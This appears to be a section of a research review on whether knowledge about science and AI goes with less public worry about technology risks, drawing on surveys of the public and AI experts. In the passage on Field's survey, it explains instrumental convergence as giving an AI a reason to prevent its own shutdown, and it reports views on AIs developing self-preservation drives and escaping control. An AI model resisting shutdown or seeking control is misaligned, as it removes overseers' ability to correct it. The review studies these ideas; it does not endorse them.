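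Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, offered a good test because hardly anyone had a view on it yet. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, surveyed 1,862 Americans in December 2006. Among those who received no information, more than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Of the minority who had heard more, 81% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47% of the rest. The obvious interpretation is that support will grow as more people hear about the technology, which the published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), calls the "familiarity hypothesis".

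People familiar with nanotechnology were less worried about it, but they were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership, pornography and gay marriage. Reading about nanotechnology is unlikely to have reduced those other worries. Kahan and colleagues concluded that something else, such as individualistic values, made people both less worried about many risks and more likely to read about new technology. The survey measured only how much people said they had heard about nanotechnology, and it can't rule out that familiarity had some effect of its own.

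To test how information affects people's views, the researchers gave about 350 randomly chosen participants a paragraph on the possible benefits of nanotechnology, such as better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and another on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in particles. The other 1,500 or so participants read only a neutral definition. Everyone then rated nanotechnology on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

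| Group | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

Hierarchical individualists who read the information were more favourable than those who didn't, while egalitarian communitarians who read it were less favourable, so the information appears to have had no effect if you look only at the bottom row. Without it, the two groups did not differ significantly. Because the researchers assigned the information at random, this is evidence that it caused the division. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, a companion paper by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, connects this to the affect heuristic. People's instant judgments of nanotechnology followed their feelings about it, while their reaction to further information depended on their values.

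The effect was small, however. Each group differed by 0.16 on a scale with a range of three points, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction. The 350 people who read the information were also split by their values, so each average comes from only a fraction of them. People were asked to compare risks with benefits, so their answers don't show that anyone became worried.

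### When knowledge and values interact

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested whether scientific knowledge keeps people from simply following their group. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Hierarchical individualists gave it an average of 3.15 and egalitarian communitarians 7.4. A difference in scientific knowledge can't explain this gap, because the two groups scored almost the same on an eight-question science quiz (6.3 for hierarchical individualists and 6.0 for egalitarian communitarians).

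The researchers combined the quiz with 14 mathematical problems into a single score. To find out whether the link between this score and worry depends on values, a regression needs a product term:

worry = b₀ + b₁K + b₂V + b₃(K × V).

K is the knowledge score and V is the person's position on the values scale, both in standard deviations from the average. Collecting the terms with K shows that one extra standard deviation of knowledge changes worry by b₁ + b₃V. Unless b₃ is zero, the link between knowledge and worry depends on a person's values and can change direction.

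Kahan and colleagues used two values scales and so had two product terms. For people who are equally far from average on both scales, the coefficients can be added together, which gives:

worry about climate change = −0.04K − 0.76V − 0.07(K × V).

Worry is also measured in standard deviations here. V is 1 for a hierarchical individualist and −1 for an egalitarian communitarian, and K is 1 for high knowledge and −1 for low knowledge. The predicted worry for a hierarchical individualist with high knowledge is −0.04 − 0.76 − 0.07 = −0.87, and the other three predictions are calculated the same way.

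| | Low knowledge | High knowledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarian | 0.73 | 0.79 | +0.06 |
| Hierarchical individualist | −0.65 | −0.87 | −0.22 |
| Gap between them | 1.38 | 1.66 | +0.28 |

As knowledge increased, the gap in worry between the two groups grew from about 4.7 points to about 5.6 on the original scale. More knowledge went with slightly more worry in one group and less in the other, so the overall correlation between science quiz scores and worry was only −0.05.

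Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern by the social consequences of holding a belief. One oil worker's opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it may lose him friends at work. He therefore benefits from believing what his colleagues believe, and if he is good with numbers and evidence, he can find better reasons for those beliefs. The researchers call this their best provisional interpretation and say it needs experimental testing.

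The interaction was also much weaker than the effect of values. Knowledge alone gave an R² of 0.01, adding values raised it to 0.30, and adding the interaction terms raised it to 0.31. The reported test statistics imply that the last increase was about 0.003 before rounding. Some of the large effect of values may come from the scales used to measure them, which include questions about whether government should limit people's choices and whether wealth should be more equal. The answers are close to political opinions, so it isn't surprising that they predict another politically divisive opinion. Kahan and colleagues reply that values separated people more than party and ideology did.

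Their results for nuclear power are quite different, and closer to the case of a feared technology. The same calculation gives:

worry about nuclear power = −0.28K − 0.34V − 0.09(K × V).

Each additional standard deviation of knowledge is associated with 0.37 less worry among hierarchical individualists and 0.19 less among egalitarian communitarians. The gap between the groups widens as knowledge increases, but more knowledgeable people worry less in both, as the deficit model predicts. Knowledge alone explained 9% of the variance in worry, and values added another 6%. That 9% is well above the roughly 1% limit that Allum and colleagues' results imply for general science knowledge and nuclear power. The difference may be partly because the score includes mathematical ability. The analysis also didn't adjust for sex or education, which may account for some of the 9%.

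*Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (Drummond and Fischhoff, 2017) examined six issues in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. It tested whether political conservatism was more strongly linked to people's views on these issues among those who scored higher on a science quiz.

| Issue | Stronger political division among people with higher quiz scores? |
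|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Yes |
| Human evolution | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes, but from only 141 people |
| The Big Bang | No clear difference |
| Nanotechnology | No clear difference |
| GM food | No clear difference |

They found a wider political gap over the Big Bang among people with more education. They found no similar pattern for nanotechnology or GM food, which had caused controversy without becoming part of America's larger political and religious conflicts. People with higher quiz scores were more likely to agree with the scientific consensus on nanotechnology. Knowledge therefore seems to go with wider division mainly when people's views on a subject already signal their political or religious side. Finding out whether superintelligence has become such a subject requires surveys of how values and politics relate to worry about AI.

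### Protecting an identity or reasoning from different beliefs

Later work gives the nanotechnology experiment only weak support. In Drummond and Fischhoff's survey, people who knew more about nanotechnology were no more politically divided over it than people who knew less. *Contested science* compared each participant's belief before and after reading evidence on nanotechnology or climate change. Only about 9% moved further in the direction they already leaned on nanotechnology, and about 12% did on climate change. The nanotechnology group consisted almost entirely of people who began strongly convinced of its benefits. Neither study refutes the original experiment, because neither repeated it or divided people by the same values, but they do suggest that most people who read balanced evidence won't move to an extreme.

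There is also a more charitable explanation of why people divide. Two people may react differently to the same evidence because they already believe different things about the world, without any wish to protect their standing in a group. Bayes' rule shows how. It multiplies a person's initial odds by the strength of each piece of evidence as she sees it:

new odds = old odds × strength of evidence 1 × strength of evidence 2.

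Suppose Ann and Bob both start at even odds that nanotechnology will do more good than harm, and both read a paragraph on its benefits and a paragraph on its risks. Ann has seen many technologies deliver what companies promised, so reading about the benefits doubles her odds and reading about the risks cuts them by a quarter. She ends at 1 × 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. Bob remembers the harm asbestos did, so the first paragraph raises his odds by only a fifth and the second halves them. He ends at 1 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, or about 38%. The figures are invented, but they show that two people who start in agreement can read the same information, reason honestly and end up disagreeing. Ann may well be an individualist and Bob an egalitarian, in which case a survey of values would show the pattern that Kahan and colleagues found.

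When researchers measure only people's values, they can't easily tell whether people are protecting their group identity or started with different beliefs. To separate the two, an experiment would have to change how much a belief matters to someone's group without changing her other beliefs, or record those beliefs beforehand and check whether values still make a difference after accounting for them.

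Drummond and Fischhoff suggest overconfidence as another possible explanation. Educated people may feel surer of their opinions whether or not they know more about the subject, and so take stronger positions on both sides. This would explain why earlier studies found the same widening gap among people who merely thought they knew a lot about climate change. Skill at defending a group's position can't easily explain that result, because those people may not have had that skill.

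Other experiments suggest that scientific knowledge can improve people's judgment of evidence. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants read scientific claims that another person disputed. Only those with more scientific literacy took account of whether the critic was an expert or had a vested interest. *Conditioning Public Opinion Perceptions by "Survey Methods 101"* tested short lessons on how to judge opinion polls. The lessons worked better for people with more scientific literacy, who became more critical of badly conducted polls whether or not the results suited their views. If knowledge mainly helped people defend their side, they would have been harsher on the polls they disliked.

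## Do people who know more about AI worry less about it?

People who say they know a lot about AI tend to like it more, and some surveys find them less anxious about it. But they don't seem less worried that AI will cause human extinction, and in one American poll they were more worried than everyone else. The results also depend on whether researchers measure self-rated knowledge, tested knowledge or use of AI, and nearly all the evidence is correlational.

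### What people get wrong about how AI works

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text. The model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting which words come next. Many chatbots can search the web, but they still write their answers this way, so they can state something false as fluently as something true. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations.

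In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed their data and found that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Far fewer knew what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question.

| What a chatbot does to answer a question | Share who chose this |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
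| Guesses which words should come next (correct) | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Has a human in the background write the answer | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the correct answer. They were also no more likely than non-users to know what a hallucination is (49% against 52%), although frequent users knew more about how AI learns to write. How often people use AI is therefore a poor measure of how well they do on tests of AI knowledge.

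Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) got better results in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* by asking about errors in plain words. In their October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, 74% agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong. People can evidently know that a system makes mistakes without knowing why.

In the same survey, 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. A machine that only follows instructions, or only looks things up in a database, could be misused but could hardly escape human control. So correcting these misconceptions might make some people more worried about superintelligence, which is the opposite of what the knowledge deficit model predicts. This is a conjecture, since neither Mishra nor Eom and colleagues report whether people who hold these beliefs worry less.

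### Anxiety about AI in general

The strongest support for the deficit model comes from student nurses. In *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,482 students at 11 universities in the Chinese province of Sichuan in 2025. The students rated their own ability to recognise, use and judge AI on 12 items, and answered 21 questions about anxiety, including about learning to use AI and losing jobs to it. Students who rated their AI literacy higher tended to be less anxious (r = −0.434). Literacy explained about 19% of the variance in anxiety, far more than science quizzes explained for most earlier technologies.

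Some of this 19% probably reflects confidence. The students also rated their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they could use AI well. It had a correlation of 0.509 with literacy and −0.425 with anxiety. These three correlations are enough to calculate how much literacy adds to a prediction based on confidence:

R² from confidence alone = 0.18

R² from confidence and literacy together = 0.24

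Literacy adds about 6 percentage points, a third of what it explains by itself. This comparison may understate literacy's contribution, because the confidence scale includes questions about how comfortable people feel with AI, and comfort is close to the opposite of anxiety.

It is also unclear how much the literacy ratings reflect teaching. The 247 students who had received formal training in AI rated their literacy only 2.4 points higher than the 613 with no training, on a scale from 12 to 84. Their anxiety was 2.3 points lower on a scale from 21 to 147, and anxiety did not differ significantly between the training groups. Training, including self-study, accounted for less than 1% of the differences in self-rated literacy. Anxiety could account for some of the rest, since an anxious student may avoid AI and then feel incompetent with it. Zeng and colleagues warn that their survey can't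 establish cause and effect. They also recruited whoever was willing to take part, and nearly 90% of the students were women, mostly around 20 years old.

The link was much weaker among trainee teachers. Satmaz and Adıyaman (2026), in *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, gave a similar self-rating scale to 335 students at one Turkish university in May 2026. Literacy correlated at −0.178 with anxiety, accounting for about 3% of the variance, and at −0.150 with negative attitudes to AI.

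The researchers then tested whether anxiety could account for the link between literacy and negative attitudes. A mediation analysis splits that link into a direct part and a part that runs through anxiety:

total link = direct link + (link from literacy to anxiety × link from anxiety to negative attitudes)

−0.157 = −0.033 + (−0.178 × 0.697)

Each figure is the difference in rating points that goes with a one-point difference in the predictor. The direct link between literacy and negative attitudes (−0.033) is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so literacy is linked to these attitudes only through anxiety.

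The data fit more than one causal order. Literacy might reduce anxiety, which might then improve attitudes, but when Satmaz and Adıyaman put negative attitudes between literacy and anxiety instead, they again found a significant indirect link. Anxiety and negative attitudes were so closely related (0.667) that the two scales may partly measure the same thing. The total link was also no longer significant when the researchers left out the three literacy items with reversed wording.

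Literacy predicted positive attitudes to AI better than it predicted low anxiety. Its correlation with positive attitudes was 0.290, for an R² of 8%, while anxiety and positive attitudes were unrelated (−0.012). Someone can find AI useful and frightening at once. Eom and colleagues' American survey found a similar pattern by education. Among people with a four-year college degree, 28% thought AI would be very or extremely beneficial to society, compared with 21% of those who had not gone beyond high school, but 48% of each group thought it would be very or extremely risky. Education is at best a rough guide to what someone knows about AI, but these results suggest that people who are more positive about AI are not necessarily less worried about it.

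Self-rated knowledge hardly predicted concern in a broader sample of Americans. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 people that the website Clearer Thinking conducted in October 2025. Participants rated how much they knew about AI, then their concern about 16 possible problems, from deepfakes and job losses to the suffering of AI systems. They rated their concern about each problem from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, so Travis M. used each person's average concern rating to measure overall concern.

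The rank correlation between self-rated knowledge of AI and overall concern, which compares the order of people's answers, was −0.06. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be between about −0.16 and 0.04, so self-rated knowledge probably explains less than 3% of the variance in concern. Travis M. also checked for a curved relationship, in which people with middling knowledge differ from those at both extremes, and found none. But only one participant claimed to know nothing about AI and only ten called themselves experts, so we can't tell from this survey whether real expertise makes a difference.

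Most other traits also predicted little. A model that combined knowledge with age, gender, education, income, class, politics, religion and several other traits explained only 8% of the variance in overall concern. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that attributes people's worry mainly to background traits such as education or politics.

The study also included an experiment in which Clearer Thinking randomly assigned 200 participants to read a one-sentence definition of each problem and 203 to read the same sentence plus a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that the extra information had no effect and sees this as support for the finding that knowledge and concern are unrelated.

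That conclusion is too strong, because the published spread of the scores suggests that the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 0.3 points. The longer texts also mostly described dangers, such as scammers who clone a child's voice, and explained little about how AI works, so the experiment doesn't test the deficit model.

### Extinction and superintelligence

In the Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), about three in ten people named chatbots as the first technology that comes to mind when they think of AI, the most common answer. A person who uses a chatbot every day may have good reason to feel relaxed about chatbots, but she learns little about superintelligence from using one.

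In the Clearer Thinking study, people who said they knew more about AI were not noticeably more or less concerned about superintelligence. Any correlation was no larger than 0.15 in either direction, or about 2% of the variance. Only spirituality had a larger correlation with concern, at 0.20. The study defined superintelligence as an AI that drastically surpasses human abilities in all domains and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully. It ranked 13th of 16 problems, although its average rating was still above "somewhat concerned" and many neighbouring problems were too close to separate.

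In a late 2024 YouGov poll of 1,110 adult US citizens, 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Among those who said they knew "a great deal" about AI, 49% were concerned. This group was 12% of the sample, or roughly 130 people, so the 49% could easily be off by ten points. These percentages correspond to a correlation of about 0.10 between claiming a great deal of knowledge and being concerned, or an R² of 1%. The link is weak, but people who claimed more knowledge were more concerned, the opposite of the pattern among the student nurses.

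Age may explain some of the link between claimed knowledge of AI and worry about it. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 34% of adults under 30 claimed to understand what AI is a great deal, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over. Younger adults also worry more about extinction. When YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult citizens in April 2023, 60% of those under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. A group with many young people will therefore tend to be more worried, regardless of how much its members know about AI.

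In the 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age alone probably can't explain a gap this large. If worry depended only on age, the figure for frequent users would be an average of the figures for their age groups, and it could approach 60% only if nearly all of them were under 30. Frequent users also weren't more fearful about everything, since 70% of them worried about nuclear weapons, compared with 69% of those who never used AI tools.

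Frequent AI users may have looked more worried only because they were more likely to have an opinion, since a respondent who answers "not sure" doesn't count as concerned. When the poll asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, frequent users were at least as likely as other Americans to support it, more likely to oppose it and much less likely to be unsure.

A similar pattern appears in YouGov's survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026, which identified people who had ever worked in the technology industry. It asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, without specifying AI. The last row of the table is 100% minus the other two rows.

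| | Have worked in technology | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 43% | 41% |
| Not concerned | 51% | 45% |
| No opinion | 6% | 14% |

Among people with an opinion, 46% of those who had worked in technology were concerned, compared with 48% of all adults. People who had worked in technology were more likely to have a view, but their views were similar to those of adults overall. The question also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and many jobs in technology involve no knowledge of AI.

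Worry about extinction has not fallen steadily as more people have used AI. YouGov's figure fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, but YouGov (2025) reports that it then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. Familiarity therefore can't be the only influence on worry, though it may have had some calming effect that the news outweighed.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) uses a better sample than these opt-in panels. It reports a 2024 survey of randomly selected Swedish adults, of whom 1,026 (about 25%) responded. Of those who gave an answer, 33.9% expected AI to lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. This measures what people expect rather than what worries them, though most people who expect such machines presumably don't welcome them.

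The researchers used a statistical method to group people by their predictions about AI's effects. They called 47% of the sample optimists, who mostly expected medical breakthroughs and little harm. Another 42% were ambivalent. Most of this group also expected medical breakthroughs, but about 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 11% of the optimists. The remaining 11% were sceptics, who expected little good or harm.

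People who rated their knowledge as good had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, compared with people who rated it as poor, after adjusting for age, gender and education. But their odds of being optimists rather than ambivalent were only 1.25 times as high, which was not statistically significant. So people who felt well informed were more likely to expect AI to have large effects, but the survey found no clear sign that they were more likely to expect humans to stay in control. General education was a better predictor here, as people with some higher education had 1.69 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalent.

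Among people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their knowledge higher expected it slightly later (a correlation of 0.14). Expecting it later may make them worry less, but the survey did not measure worry.

These surveys all measured knowledge by self-ratings or AI use. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) gave 472 Serbian adults a knowledge test of only four questions. Higher scores were associated with more positive attitudes to AI, with standardised coefficients of 0.24 for men and 0.13 for women. Scores had no direct link with seeing ChatGPT as a danger to humanity.

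Among women, however, the link depended on authoritarianism, a preference for order, tradition and obedience to authority. Measured in standard deviations from the average, it was roughly:

link between knowledge and seeing a danger = 0.11 × authoritarianism.

More knowledge went with seeing slightly less danger for women one standard deviation below average in authoritarianism (−0.11), and slightly more for women one standard deviation above average (0.11). These associations cancel out across the whole group. The researchers call their analysis exploratory because they tested many combinations of traits and adjusted the model after seeing the data. The finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it, preferably with a longer test and a question about machines more powerful than ChatGPT.

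| Study | Measure of knowledge | Attitude | Result for people with more knowledge or use | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Self-rated | Anxiety about AI | Less anxious (−0.43) | 19% |
| Satmaz and Adıyaman | Self-rated | Anxiety about AI | Less anxious (−0.18) | 3% |
| Travis M. | Self-rated | Average of 16 concerns | No clear difference (−0.06) | 0.4% |
| YouGov, 2024 | Self-rated | Human extinction by AI | More concerned (about 0.10) | 1% |
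| YouGov, 2023 | Use | Human extinction by AI | More concerned (63% against 37%) | Not available |
| Jovančević and colleagues | Tested | ChatGPT as a danger to humanity | No direct link | Not available |

Confidence in using AI could explain much of the contrast between the top and bottom of the table. A nurse who is good with AI has less reason to fear looking foolish on the ward or losing her job to a colleague who is better with it, but her skill doesn't protect her from human extinction. The samples also differ in many other ways, so asking the same people about both kinds of worry would be a much better test.

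### Knowing less and wanting AI more

Willingness to use AI is a separate attitude from worry about it, and can be higher among people who know less about AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, used data from several countries and six further studies. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds*, they defined literacy as objective knowledge of AI and receptivity as interest in having AI complete tasks. People who knew less were typically more receptive, contrary to what participants in four other surveys had expected.

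Tully and colleagues attribute the link between lower AI literacy and greater receptivity to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot works may feel awe when it writes a poem, because writing poems seems to require something uniquely human. Someone who knows that it predicts words from patterns in existing text may be less impressed. If this explanation is right, the link should depend on the task, since few people feel awe when a computer sorts a list of numbers. In *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity*, a summary of the same research, Longoni reports that the link did depend on whether a task seemed to require human qualities.

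The studies don't show that people who know less about AI fear it less. Tully and colleagues found that differences in people's fear of AI's impact on humanity did not explain the link between knowing less about AI and being more interested in using it, so interest in using AI is a poor guide to fear of it. Awe might even increase worry about superintelligence, since people who think AI works by magic have no particular reason to think its powers are limited.

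The finding may also be narrower than its title suggests. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) reanalysed one of the six studies, which had combined people's use of several kinds of AI tool into one measure. The reanalysis best supported a more modest claim, that people with lower literacy were more likely to have tried several of the less common tools. Someone can try an unusual tool once without wanting AI to do their work, so it is harder to infer from this usage that people who know little about AI have a general appetite for it. The criticism does not undermine the other five studies.

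AI literacy may be too broad to have a single effect on attitudes. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) separated practical AI skills from an understanding of AI ethics, and asked people whether they found particular uses of AI acceptable. Those who understood more about the ethics found both personal and professional uses slightly less acceptable. Practical skills had no clear link with acceptance of personal uses. A course on writing better prompts and a course on how AI can discriminate would both raise AI literacy, but there is little reason to expect them to change attitudes in the same direction.

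## Does expertise in AI settle the question?

Surveys of AI experts show the attitudes of people with a level of technical knowledge that few respondents to ordinary surveys have. If technical knowledge drove attitudes, experts should differ from the public and mostly agree with one another. Experts do differ from the public in being far more optimistic about what AI will do for jobs, medicine and the economy, but they disagree widely with one another about whether it could cause human extinction.

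### How far experts differ from the public

In 2025 the Pew Research Center compared more than 5,000 US adults with about 1,000 AI experts. The table combines figures from Robert Wiblin's podcast interview with Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, and from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026).

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about AI's effect on jobs | 73% | 23% |
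| Positive about its effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| Positive about its effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Would trust AI with important decisions | 51% | 13% |
| Think Americans interact with AI several times a day or more | nearly 80% | 27% |

The gaps are very large, but none of these questions is about superintelligence. The last one is factual, and the experts aren't necessarily right about it. They may be counting spam filters and film recommendations, or generalising from friends who also work with AI.

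Even a gap this large tells us little about why members of the public disagree with each other, because hardly any of them are experts. Suppose one adult in a thousand is. The share of the variance in views about jobs that expertise explains across the population is then roughly

R² = (0.001 × 0.999 × 0.50²) ÷ (0.23 × 0.77) ≈ 0.0014,

where 0.50 is the gap between the two groups and 0.23 is the share of the public with a positive view. So expertise could make an enormous difference to the few people who have it and still account for about 0.1% of the differences between people's answers.

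A German study from early 2023 comes closer to the subject of superintelligence. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes how 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each rated a random 15 of 71 statements about the future, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Participants judged how likely, risky and beneficial each development was, and how positive they felt about it overall. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026), an account of the published version, reports that the experts on average considered the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. It also reports that the experts considered existential threats and a total loss of human control highly unlikely, while the public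 thought them more likely and was deeply concerned.

The two groups also weighed risks and benefits differently. A simple model of a person's overall judgment is

overall value = a × benefit − b × risk.

Usefulness counted about three times as much as risk in the experts' judgments, while risk counted for much more among the public than among the experts. An expert and a layperson who agreed exactly on how risky and how useful something was could therefore disagree about whether it was good. This looks like a difference in values, although an expert may also discount a risk because she thinks engineers will fix it.

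Petrova reports that the experts' ratings varied more from one statement to the next, which might mean that they distinguish better between uses of AI. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. Each person rated 15 statements, so only about 25 experts rated each statement, compared with about 235 members of the public. If individual ratings are equally spread out in both groups, the experts' averages have about three times the sampling error of the public's. The experts' average for any single statement, including those about existential threats, is therefore only a rough estimate.

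### Experts disagree about extinction

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both estimates. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives a probability of about 50% that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. All three have far more technical knowledge than nearly all respondents to the public surveys.

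These might be unusual individuals, but large surveys also find wide disagreement. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered this question.

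The difference between these two averages shows how much the researchers disagreed. By definition, the lower half gave answers of 5% or less, so their average was somewhere between 0% and 5%. The overall mean is halfway between the averages of the two halves, which gives

average of the upper half = 2 × 16.2% − average of the lower half ≥ 27.4%.

So half of these researchers thought the chance was at most one in twenty, and the other half gave an average of more than one in four. Depending on the survey question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

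Other surveys seem to point in opposite directions, though their results may be compatible. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "our survey suggests not", based on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might not describe herself as worried about it but still want a slowdown, either because she thinks 5% is too high or because of other risks, such as cyberattacks or job losses.

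### Which technical knowledge goes with concern?

"Technical knowledge" could mean knowing how to build an AI system or knowing the arguments that a very capable one might escape control. Field measured both. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated their familiarity with four machine learning concepts, such as logistic regression, and four AI safety concepts. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to pursue certain sub-goals. For example, a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that whatever the task is.

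Only 21% said they knew this concept well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who were more familiar with it tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (r = −0.23, R² = 5%). Another safety concept is scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among participants familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Knowledge of machine learning was not associated with concern in the same way, and the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with it than the rest.

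Field's survey is weak evidence for his suggestion that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. His suggestion could be true, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who work in AI safety have to know its vocabulary. Similarly, people who can define transubstantiation are probably more likely than others to be Catholic, but learning the word would convert few atheists.

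A handful of people may even have produced the whole correlation. The table shows average agreement with four of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
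| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off badly behaved AIs | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7, so there were probably only seven of them. Their answers on whether risks are overstated differ so much from everyone else's that being a safety researcher has a correlation of about −0.4 with agreeing. If being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, which is a guess, these seven people alone would produce a correlation of −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 between knowing the concept and agreeing that risks are overstated, even if knowing it made no difference to anyone else.

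Participants may also know the idea without knowing its name. About half agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, and the three groups gave similar answers. They differed much more on whether people could switch such a system off. The groups therefore seem to disagree less about what a very capable AI would want than about whether humans could stop it, and it isn't obvious that people would learn the answer to that in a machine learning course.

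Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four texts. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news story about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise could have been due to chance. With 87 people left at that stage, or about 22 per text, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Agreeing about today's AI and disagreeing about 2030

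A survey by the AI company Anthropic suggests that knowledge of what AI can already do does not explain why experts and the public disagree. According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of AI's present abilities. Their expectations for the near future were very different. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

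When the researchers entered each person's answers into an economic model, the median prediction for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% a year for the public and 17.1% for staff. Differences in how much time people expected AI to save contributed most to this gap. Staff may expect large savings because they have experienced them. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of staff. Such experience is also a kind of knowledge, but a quiz about language models wouldn't measure it.

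The survey measured expectations rather than worry, and a Nobel-level discovery is far short of superintelligence. But one result is relevant to worry. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. So the groups seem to have similar ideas about what powerful AI would do to jobs, and to disagree mainly about how powerful AI will soon be.

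### Why experts and the public differ

Knowledge and experience probably explain part of the gap, but experts differ from the public in many other ways. AI researchers are more often men and nearly always have degrees. If every expert were a man and half the public were women, sex could explain a gap at most half as large as the difference between men's and women's views. For sex to explain the 50-point gap on jobs, men in the general public would have to be 100 points more positive than women. Education doesn't seem to be enough either, since Eom and colleagues found that graduates were only 7 points more likely than people with no college education to expect large benefits for society.

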